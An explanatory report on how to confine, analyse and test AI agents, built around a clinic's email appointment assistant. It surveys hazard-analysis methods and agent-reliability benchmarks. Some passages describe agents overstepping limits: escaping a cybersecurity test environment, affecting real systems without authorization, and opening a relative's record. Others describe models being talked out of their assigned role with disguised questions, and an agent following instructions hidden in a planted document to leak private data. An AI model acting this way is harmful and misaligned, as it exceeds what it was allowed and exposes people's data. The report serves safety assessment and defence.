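The best closed models did much better than the open ones, so instructions can work fairly well, though not perfectly. Claude Opus 4.1 answered about one off-topic question in twenty, and Lei and colleagues report that they got it and GPT-5 to answer coding questions outside their roles by disguising the questions further. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

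One lapse can also lead to others. In a separate test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 at first refused 69% of disguised questions, but after answering one, it refused only 3% of later ones. A supplier that tests each question in a fresh conversation would miss this drop.

Lei and colleagues found a simple fix that sometimes works. After each user message, they added a sentence telling the model to disregard the text above and go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98% of the proper ones. The same sentence reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of proper questions from 97% to 57%. A supplier would therefore have to test the fix on its own model, and probably again after each update.

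Training can change the model itself. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to confine small models to chosen tasks. One experiment allowed a model with about 7 billion parameters to do six kinds of language work, such as summarising news and judging whether a film review is positive. The training used mathematics and programming as examples of what to refuse. The tests also included kinds of request left out of the training, such as biology questions and recipes.

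| Method | Refused allowed requests | Refused mathematics and programming | Refused other forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit Breakers is a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of forbidden requests so it can't produce a normal answer. A probe is a small separate program that allows or blocks a request based on the model's internal state. Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show, and the models are small by current standards.

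Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse requests on subjects it had seen in training, but it still answered nearly three quarters of the other forbidden requests. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better when they trained on more kinds of forbidden request. A supplier can collect many kinds but not all of them, because the list of things an appointment assistant shouldn't do has no end.

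Both studies mostly used requests that were plainly irrelevant without their disguise. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a harmless but forbidden question has lost control of its role and may fail in more serious ways too. That is plausible, but their test doesn't establish it. Getting help with geometry from the clinic's assistant doesn't harm a patient. The dangerous emails, like the one from the man who cancels because of chest pain, are much closer to the assistant's real work.

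Agents can also break a limit through their actions, without answering any improper question. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents doing security work respect the user's stated limits. A count of successful tasks would miss some violations, because an agent may cross a limit and still fail at its task, so the benchmark also examines the whole sequence of actions. Models with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how well they kept to the limits. A supplier therefore can't assume that a more capable model will stay within its boundary more reliably.

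### Noticing that a request lies outside

Neither instructions nor training confines a model completely, so a supplier may want a separate check that detects when the system has left its boundary. The system can then abstain, either by declining to act or by passing the request to a person.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting inputs that differ from those a system is meant for. With a narrow model, engineers often compare a new input with the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on adult chest X-rays, an X-ray of a child's hand differs clearly from the training data, and the model's answer deserves little trust.

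That comparison is much less informative for the clinic, because developers train general models on text about nearly everything. A question about organic chemistry may be familiar to the model but irrelevant to an appointment system, while an email asking for an ordinary check-up may be unfamiliar because it is written in a regional dialect. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) therefore compares each request with requests within an agent's assigned scope, and looks inside the model for signs of a mismatch. The probe that Yunis and colleagues trained works on the same principle.

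This definition of "unfamiliar" suits the clinic better, but somebody has to supply examples of what belongs, which brings back the problem of specifying the boundary. An input can also resemble those examples without belonging among them. When Lei and colleagues plotted the questions for their medical scheduler by similarity, the disguised questions lay closer to the proper ones than the plain off-topic questions did. The email about chest pain resembles a routine cancellation even without a disguise, because nearly all of its words could appear in one.

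Even a good detector can create a lot of work when most requests are proper. Suppose 4 of the clinic's 200 daily emails are outside the boundary and the supplier's detector has the same error rates as the probe in the table. It would catch between three and four of them on an average day, and miss about 90 over a working year of 250 days. It would also stop about 37 of the 196 proper emails each day, so roughly nine in ten of the emails sent to the receptionist would be false alarms. She might soon start approving them without reading closely.

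The supplier could change the threshold for raising an alarm, but reducing one kind of error would increase the other. A car's fog sensor also makes mistakes, but engineers can check it against a measured distance. To judge the email detector, the supplier needs people to read a sample of emails and agree on which ones were outside the boundary. It would also have to repeat this check as patients' habits change, a form of monitoring covered in a later section.

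### What a narrow boundary gives up

People often choose a general model because they don't know in advance what they will need. In one afternoon, a lawyer might ask a chatbot to shorten a letter, add up a column of expenses and suggest a restaurant. A boundary around any one of these tasks would exclude the other two.

The clinic loses little by giving up this generality, and an analyst can then work through the hazards of the narrower job. A restriction can also remove hazards entirely. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a medical-advice system doesn't need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so its designers should make sure that it can't.

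Confining a model to a permitted job also makes it refuse some proper questions within that job, and this may affect some people more than others. Lei and colleagues found that Mistral accepted 73% of proper questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. At a clinic, such a system would keep to its role partly by turning away patients because of the language they write in. Khlaaf's category of protected characteristics should prompt a supplier to check for this disparity.

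As a middle course, the developer of a general chatbot could write boundaries for a few common uses, assess each of those uses, and offer the rest without any claim about reliability. The results from Yunis and colleagues suggest that one model can support several permitted tasks. The unassessed uses could still do harm, so the developer would also need to test for dangerous capabilities.

Users would also have to know which kind of use they were making of the model. Suppose a developer has assessed its chatbot for summarising contracts but not for giving legal advice. A tenant asks for a summary of her lease, then asks whether to sign it. To warn her, the chatbot would have to detect that the second request was outside the assessed use, even though it concerns the same document and follows naturally from the first.

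## Which methods for finding hazards still work?

A supplier that has defined an operating boundary still has to work out what could go wrong inside it. Safety engineers have several methods for this, all older than today's general-purpose models. FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA help find hazards or their causes. The risk matrix and probabilistic risk assessment help judge how much each hazard matters.

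| Method | What analysts need first | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of the system's parts and what each one does | A table of the ways each part can fail, and the effects |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | A diagram of the combinations of causes that could bring it about |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A design split into steps, with the intended behaviour of each | A list of deviations from that behaviour, with causes and consequences |
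| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The losses to prevent, and a map of who or what controls what | Unsafe control actions, and safety requirements that rule them out |
| Risk matrix from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard | A list of hazards | A rank for each hazard, based on severity and likelihood |
| Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) | Sequences of events, with a probability for each step | An estimate of how likely harm of a given size is |

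### Working up from the parts

An engineer who applies FMEA to a syringe pump lists its parts, such as the motor, battery and pressure sensor, and writes down how each could fail and what the pump would then do. A flat battery stops the pump, while a stuck sensor may let it push against a blocked tube. Manufacturers keep records of how often such parts fail, so the engineer can often add a failure rate to each line.

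Khlaaf considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI systems. Engineers developed both methods for hardware parts that fail at random and at measured rates, whereas software failures are systematic. FMEA also looks for defects in single components, so it misses harm that emerges when components interact. She suspects the term "software FMEA" has misled AI researchers, because engineers typically use it for programmable controllers and chips that most software developers would hardly call software.

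Pan and colleagues nevertheless adapt FMEA to AI. They sort failures into four levels, shown here with examples from the clinic.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or a tool gives a wrong result | The model reads "3/4" as 4 March |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check or fails to stop | The calendar responds slowly, so the assistant books the same visit three times |
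| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent oversteps its permissions or breaks a rule on privacy, honesty or oversight | The assistant opens the husband's record to find a time that suits both |
| 4. Network and governance | Agents lose or distort information between them, or oversight of them is weak | The assistant sends a hospital's booking agent a summary that leaves out the patient's recent surgery |

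One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity tests in which AI agents escaped their test environment. An agent found a way out (level 1), continued past the limits of the test (level 2) and affected real systems without authorization (level 3), while the people running the test did not oversee it closely enough (level 4).

Their AI version of FMEA lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. For "unsafe actions", the causes include excess permissions and an ambiguous operating procedure. One warning sign is an attempt to delete something, and the controls include asking a person to confirm the action and being able to undo it. The clinic's supplier could use an entry like this to decide what to log and what to block.

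However, the table has no column for effects and no scores for severity or likelihood. Nobody could fill these in without knowing the application, and Pan and colleagues leave engineers to define severity for each system. They also acknowledge that the effects of their recommended controls on reliability in the field have not been quantified.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for component defects if it is part of a wider assessment of the system. She objects to measuring software by random failure rates, but the table from Pan and colleagues contains none, so her objection doesn't apply to it. Pan and colleagues are right that systematic failures can still have causes and warning signs worth recording, and their four levels keep an engineer from looking only at the model.

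Khlaaf is right that working up from the parts is a poor way to discover emergent harm. The table does include emergent failures, such as agents that deadlock or defer to one another, but researchers had already seen these elsewhere, so those rows help an engineer check for known problems rather than find new ones. For the man who cancels because of chest pain, the closest entry is the ambiguous operating procedure. An analyst who already suspected the assistant's instructions would see the connection, but the entry wouldn't help anyone else work out which instruction is missing.

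### Working back from the harm

Fault trees run in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

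For the clinic, the unwanted event might be that a patient loses a visit and nobody notices in time. This requires a wrong cancellation AND a receptionist who fails to spot it. The wrong cancellation could come from a misread date OR a mix-up between two patients OR a message from a stranger posing as the patient. Security engineers would study the last of these causes through threat modelling.

Suppose that in every 10,000 emails the assistant wrongly cancels 16 visits, ten because of dates, five because of mix-ups and one because of a stranger. If the receptionist misses one in ten of these, an average of 1.6 patients lose a visit, or about eight a year at 50,000 emails a year. The tree also shows where to spend money. Perfect date reading would prevent ten of the 16, while a better check by the receptionist would reduce the harm from all three causes.

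The calculation assumes that the receptionist is equally likely to miss any wrong cancellation. If the assistant's mistakes tend to look reasonable to people too, she might miss half of them, and the clinic would lose 40 visits a year instead of eight.

A tree also needs a rate for each cause at the bottom. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a power grid. Engineers can split a grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but they can't easily split a neural network into such parts. The clinic's tree therefore stops at "the model misreads a date", and the supplier has to measure how often that happens by testing the assistant on emails like those the clinic receives.

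A developer without an operating boundary doesn't know which unwanted events to put at the top of a fault tree, or whether there will be a receptionist to put beneath the AND gate. The developer can still draw a tree for an event that doesn't depend on the application, such as the theft of the model from the developer's servers.

### Hazards when every part works

STPA suits cases like the man with chest pain, where no part breaks. Nancy Leveson developed it from her theory that accidents result from inadequate control, not just chains of broken parts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that, on this view, most accidents in complex software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

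*RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps. Analysts define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system they are studying. They draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out why those actions might occur, and derive safety requirements. The clinic's supplier could begin like this:

- **Loss:** a patient comes to harm because treatment starts too late.
- **Hazard:** a patient who needs prompt care has no visit booked, and no doctor or nurse knows.

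The control structure comes next. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. It acts on something and needs feedback about the result.

| Controller | What it acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The assistant | Writes its instructions, sets its permissions | Logs, complaints from the clinic |
| Assistant | The calendar | Books, moves and cancels visits | List of visits and free times |
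| Assistant | The receptionist's list of emails to check | Flags an email | None |
| Receptionist | The calendar | Restores or rebooks visits | The calendar, flagged emails |

Drawing the table already shows that the assistant can't check whether the receptionist has seen a flagged email, so it can't remind her or try someone else if she hasn't.

The analyst then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives these as leaving the action out, taking it when it causes a hazard, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing it for the wrong length of time. For the action "flag an email for the receptionist", the results might be:

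| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant doesn't flag the email about chest pain and simply cancels the visit |
| Provided, causing a hazard | The assistant flags so many routine emails that the receptionist overlooks an urgent one |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant flags the email only after cancelling, and another patient has taken the slot |
| Wrong duration | The flag expires after 24 hours, over a weekend when the clinic is closed |

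To explain the first of these, the analyst looks for circumstances that would cause it. The supplier may have told the assistant to refer medical questions, but the man didn't ask one. The calendar may also show the assistant only the time of a visit, not the reason for it. In both cases, the software does what its designers intended.

A safety requirement could then read: "If a message mentions a symptom, the assistant must flag it and leave the visit in place, and the flag must stay until a member of staff clears it." This deals with the missing flag, the wrong order and the early expiry, provided the assistant recognises the symptom. It doesn't help the overloaded receptionist and may add to her work. To avoid relying on the model to recognise symptoms, the supplier could apply the hold suggested earlier for post-surgery visits to every cancellation. If 20 of the day's 200 emails are cancellations,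 the receptionist would have 20 to confirm.

*RL-STPA* describes STPA as a worst-case method, so the supplier gets a list of dangerous actions but no estimate of how likely each one is.

The system boundary in the first step, unlike an operating boundary, determines which people and software the analysis covers. The developer of a general model can draw it around its own company. Mylius points out that advanced AI models operate within systems of input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident procedures, whose interactions may be unsafe in ways that checking each one separately would not reveal. A developer can use STPA on these safeguards without knowing its customers, but it cannot diagram the customers' side of the system.

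Analysts can also turn any hazard into a requirement by stating that it must not occur, but the requirement may be hard to check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes one such requirement, that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. To verify it, a developer would have to know everything the model can do. By contrast, the clinic's supplier can test its requirement about symptoms by writing a few hundred emails.

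### The same action in a HAZOP

Engineers in the chemical industry created HAZOP for their plants. A team goes through the design one part at a time and combines the intended behaviour with a fixed set of guidewords. For a pipe, "no", "more" and "reverse" lead the team to consider no flow, too much flow and flow in the wrong direction. For the assistant's flag, the team might ask:

| Guideword | Question |
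|---|---|
| No | What if the assistant doesn't flag the email? |
| More | What if it flags more emails than the receptionist can read? |
| Less | What if it marks the email as less urgent than it is? |
| As well as | What if it flags the email and also tells the patient that everything is settled? |
| Part of | What if the flag comes with a summary that leaves out the chest pain? |
| Reverse | What if it removes a flag that a nurse has set? |
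| Other than | What if it flags the record of another patient with the same surname? |
| Early or late | What if the flag arrives after the receptionist has gone home? |

Some of these questions repeat findings from the STPA table, but the incomplete summary and the wrong record are new. An STPA analyst could list both under "provided, causing a hazard", but no question would prompt the analyst to think of them. In turn, a HAZOP team that studies one action at a time might not notice that the assistant gets no feedback about its flags. Mylius presents STPA as a way to fill gaps left by FMEA and HAZOP, but in this small example HAZOP also helps catch what an STPA analyst could easily miss.

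A HAZOP takes time. With eight questions for each of ten actions, the clinic's team would have 80 questions to discuss, and many would reveal no hazard.

The method also needs a statement of what each step should do. Every summary leaves something out, so the guideword "part of" means little for a general chatbot until someone decides which omissions matter. The clinic can decide that a summary must never leave out a symptom. HAZOP may work better for AI systems with a narrower purpose. Khlaaf cites an adaptation for testing computer vision as one of the few attempts by AI researchers to borrow such techniques.

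### Do structured methods find more?

The AI developers' safety frameworks that Mylius reviewed mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. If a good discussion finds the same hazards as STPA, a developer has little reason to fill in STPA's tables.

Google has published a pilot study that applied STPA to the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, two engineers working only part-time for five months found defects that, if known in advance, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. But the engineers made this judgement with hindsight, and the study examined a large company's online services rather than the behaviour of a language model.

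For AI, Mylius cites case studies in which Rismani and colleagues used STPA on narrow systems and showed how unsafe control actions could lead to losses. Mylius's own analysis of an advanced AI system found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. But the analysis demonstrated only one method, so it can't show how many of the same causes a group of experienced people would have found by talking. A fairer test would give the same system to two equally experienced teams, only one of which used STPA, and compare their lists with what later went wrong.

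Mylius also expects a systematic method to let language models do more of the analysis, which would save experts' time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one such tool, which uses a language model to carry out STPA. Checking for the four forms of unsafe control action identified hazards such as a model call that nobody logs, a report emailed while it still contains errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. The paper claims that classical STPA never raises these hazards. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of subject, because analysts normally study the product and not the tool used to study it. The finding still gives a supplier that automates its hazard analysis a good reason to include the tool in that analysis.

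A checklist is another inexpensive aid. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a non-exhaustive one for general-purpose AI, with entries ranging from training data to effects on society. One entry concerns data that organisations share without proper documentation. It might prompt the clinic's supplier to ask whether the letter R in the appointment records stands for "routine" or "referral", which neither the STPA tables nor the HAZOP questions above would have raised. The developer of a general model can also use a checklist, because it doesn't require an operating boundary.

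### Ranking the hazards

These methods can easily identify a hundred hazards, and the supplier can't fix them all at once. MIL-STD-882E provides a grid for ranking them. Khlaaf and colleagues adapted the grid in 2022 for language models that write code. Khlaaf's later proposal uses the same severity categories, which are shortened here.

| Category | Examples of harm |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage |
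| 2. Critical | Manipulation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential errors affecting many people |
| 3. Major | Injury; consequential errors affecting a few people |
| 4. Minor | Injury or error without long-term harm |

The analyst combines the category with one of five frequencies, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A hazard rated 2C is critical and occasional. After adding a safeguard, the analyst rates the hazard again and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains.

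Khlaaf criticises the 2022 version, on which she was lead author, for not clearly explaining how to use it across many applications. Its list of places to look for hazards had entries such as "system design", which were too general to guide anyone. She added the written operating boundary to solve this.

Frequency ratings are hard to assign even when the system has a defined boundary. In one example, Khlaaf describes "occasional" both as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 and as something that "will occur several times". Suppose the clinic's assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one email out of 20,000. That is far below 1 in 1,000, so the hazard seems to deserve a lower rating than "occasional". But the clinic receives 50,000 emails a year, so the mistake will occur two or three times a year and will soon have occurred several times. The analyst must therefore state whether the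 rating applies to one email or to a year of use.

The choice matters even more for the developer of a general model. At a billion requests a day, a mistake in one of every 20,000 requests would occur 50,000 times a day. If the developer counted occurrences across all its customers, almost every hazard it could think of would be "frequent", and the grid would no longer help choose what to fix first.

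### Where the probabilities come from

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses numerical probabilities instead of letters. In a nuclear power station, analysts trace sequences of events that could damage the reactor core. They often draw an event tree. The tree starts from one event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of that outcome. Jackson and colleagues note that PRA relies on analysts being able to identify most ways of failing in advance, which makes it a poor fit for language models in open-ended use.

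Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA to general-purpose AI. Because they can't list every hazard, they give assessors a classification to work through. It covers an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, and access to tools and surroundings, and the areas of life the system could affect. Assessors take one item at a time and imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. They consider both the harm a system could cause by making mistakes and the harm it could cause by doing something well. An analyst who looked only for mistakes could overlook the man with chest pain, because the assistant carries out his request perfectly.

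Assessors then trace a path from the system to the harm. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an attacker plants a misleading document among an AI system's reference texts. When the system retrieves the document to answer an ordinary question, it follows the instructions hidden in it and forwards private data to an outsider.

For such a path, assessors choose from broad likelihood bands, each of which may span a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because AI has no long record of failures for calculating exact probabilities. For the steps that take place in society, assessors will mostly rely on structured expert judgement, supported by tests and comparable events where these exist. They must write down their evidence and reasoning so that others can at least see where a number came from.

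Uncertainty accumulates along a path. Suppose experts believe that each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%. The probability of the whole path then ranges from one in a million to one in a thousand. A regulator might ignore the first figure and ban a product because of the second. Errors in separate steps may partly cancel out, but they won't if the experts were too optimistic about every step for the same reason.

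Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describe weaknesses in every source of data for such estimates. Tests show whether a model has an ability, but not how often somebody will use it to cause harm. Incident records suffer from selective reporting and often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts can fill gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without tests or incidents to calibrate against, so their judgement is least dependable for harms that have never happened, which are the harms assessors most need it for.

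Some researchers are trying to make expert judgement cheaper. The cyber-risk estimates mentioned earlier, which break an attack into steps, use both human experts and language models that play the part of experts. The researchers turn the answers for each step into a curve that shows how plausible each probability is. A computer then draws a value from every curve, calculates the resulting damage and repeats this many times to produce a range instead of a single figure. That range can be misleadingly narrow if all the experts share a mistaken assumption, as simulated experts built on one model may well do.

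The steps may also influence one another. A criminal skilled enough to break into a company's network is probably also better at avoiding detection once inside. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten quantities has 45. Analysts rarely have data on so many pairs. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how events affect each other's probabilities, can represent these links, but the number of estimates needed for an event doubles with each yes-or-no condition it depends on, so an event with ten conditions requires 1,024.

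Jackson and colleagues call the method of Wisakanto and colleagues "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement. The method makes assessors look beyond familiar dangers and explain their estimates, but people could find out whether the estimates are accurate only by comparing many of them with what later happened.

This method also uses boundaries, since Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors define the scope of use at the start. They prefer a broad scope because a conveniently narrow one can leave real dangers out of the assessment. That warning also applies to Khlaaf's approach. A supplier that limits the scope to "routine visits only" might forget that patients with urgent problems will write to the same address.

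A narrow scope lets the clinic's supplier replace some judgements with counts. The supplier can send the assistant test emails to measure how often it misreads dates, and can check how many wrong cancellations the receptionist catches. It can't count how many strangers will try to trick the assistant next year, so that branch of the fault tree still depends on judgement.

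## How reliable are today's agents when the same task is repeated or varied?

The clinic's supplier can test its assistant by emailing it a request to move a visit and checking the calendar afterwards. If the assistant moves the right visit, the supplier still doesn't know whether it would do so again tomorrow, or if another patient worded the request differently. A language model can respond differently to identical inputs, and a benchmark that runs each task only once can't measure that variation.

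If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. Another agent could have the same average because it always succeeds at nine of ten equally common kinds of task and always fails at the tenth. A clinic using the second agent to handle email could send the tenth kind to the receptionist. It couldn't do this with the first agent, which might fail on any email.

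Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models for this problem and several related ones in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Princeton publishes the detailed scores online.

### Four properties from engineering

The researchers surveyed how safety-critical industries judge reliability and found four recurring concerns. They then looked for a way to measure each one in an AI agent.

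| Property | Example from engineering | What the researchers measure in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Flight-critical software must behave the same way every time | Whether repeated runs agree in their results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Car makers consider sensor limits that can cause danger even when every part works as designed | How much accuracy the agent loses when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase a request |
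| Predictability | Nuclear analysts model thousands of possible failures in advance | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give the classical engineering measure of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period, because general agents lack the agreed definition of failure, operational profile and fixed conditions it requires. Their scores therefore describe how agents behaved in particular tests and can't be read as failure rates in use. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks.

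### How the scores work

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one it solves in three of five scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the agent has behaved the same way every time. An assistant that always misreads "3/4" would be perfectly consistent on that email, which would make the fault easy to find.

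An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated this measure. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula overestimated how much the runs varied, so every task with mixed results scored zero, whether the agent succeeded in four runs out of five or only three. Four readers independently reported the error, and all the figures below come from the corrected version.

Consistency also covers which actions an agent takes and in what order. Suppose the clinic's assistant finds a visit, searches the calendar, moves the visit and sends a reply. In a second run it takes the same four actions but sends the reply before moving the visit. The two runs score 1 for their mix of actions but only 0.5 for order, because two of the four positions differ. The order can matter a great deal, because in the second run the patient would already have a confirmation if the calendar rejected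 the change.

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without deliberately introduced tool failures:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, up to a maximum of 1

If faults reduce an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, it scores 0.9 (72/80) for robustness to faults. The researchers calculate robustness to rephrased instructions and changed data formats in the same way.

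Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence is right on average. The researchers sort tasks into ten bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and weight each gap by the band's share of tasks:

calibration = 1 − sum of (share of tasks in band × gap in band)

Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence on 60 of 100 tasks but gets 75% of them right. On the other 40, it claims 50% confidence and gets 50% right. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.91.

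An agent that gets 80% of its tasks right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which tasks to check. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They pair each task the agent got right with each one it got wrong, and count how often it reported higher confidence on the right one. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, a tie counts as half, so an agent that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance.

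The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-level violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96.

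Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is a single score that reflects both calibration and discrimination. The researchers keep safety out of the average because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe behind good scores elsewhere. The safety score has a similar weakness, though, because an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%.

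### The tests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The version of GAIA they used has 165 questions, which may require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

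Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Results can still vary at that setting because of rounding in arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

The researchers then varied the conditions. They made 20% of tool calls fail at first, for example with a timeout or a server error. They changed field names and date formats. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the records of each run for rule violations.

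### Accuracy improved more than consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton report that agents' average accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. They conclude that two years of large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

The two scales aren't directly comparable, however. The agent with 17% accuracy scores 0.69 for reliability partly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly, which gives it an outcome consistency of 0.80. It also has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. Weak agents thus start with a fairly high reliability score, which leaves later models less room to improve. The individual measures are more informative than the overall score.

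The table compares GPT-5.2 (December 2025) with GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The GAIA data come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench data come from the GPT-5.5 τ-bench page and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 on GAIA | GPT-5.5 on GAIA | GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 63% | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
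| Fault robustness | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled with the newer model, but outcome consistency hardly changed. The model was still about as likely to solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Nearly all of the rise in its overall GAIA score came from robustness, mainly because GPT-5.2 had handled tool failures poorly.

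Across all 15 agents, the mix of actions varied less between runs than their order. Averaged over the two benchmarks, consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

Most agents handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but rephrased instructions caused more trouble. On GAIA, robustness to rephrasing ranged from 1.00 down to 0.66, so one agent lost about a third of its accuracy when its instructions were reworded. Rephrasing matters more for the clinic, because its calendar sends data in a fixed format while patients word their requests in different ways.

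Calibration clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. The most accurate agent, at 80%, had an average discrimination of only 0.54. It estimated its overall success rate fairly well but hardly distinguished the tasks it had failed from those it had completed.

Newer models generally broke fewer rules in the airline tests. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

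### Structured and open-ended work

Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's more structured airline environment may make consistent behaviour easier. A customer can ask for a flight change in many ways, but the agent has only a few tools for making it. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send the agent to a different website, and each later step may take it further from the right answer.

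This would be good news for the clinic, because booking appointments resembles booking flights, and it would give suppliers another reason to define a narrow operating boundary. But the researchers caution that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the way they ran the tests could also explain the difference. The two benchmarks also used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. To isolate the effect of structure, someone would have to give the same agents the same tasks with more and with fewer restrictions.

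### How far to trust the scores

The fault test was milder than it sounds. In the pseudocode from Rabanser and colleagues, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If 20% of calls fail at first, about 2% still fail after the retries (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). On a task that takes ten calls, an agent that gave up whenever a call still failed would keep about 81% of its accuracy. High scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a longer outage.

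The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation. The severity weights are also lenient. The researchers instruct GPT-4o to rate the exposure of personal data as "high", 6 to 8 points out of 10, but then convert scores in that range to "medium", which carries half the maximum weight. A clinic would probably want to weight a leaked patient record more heavily.

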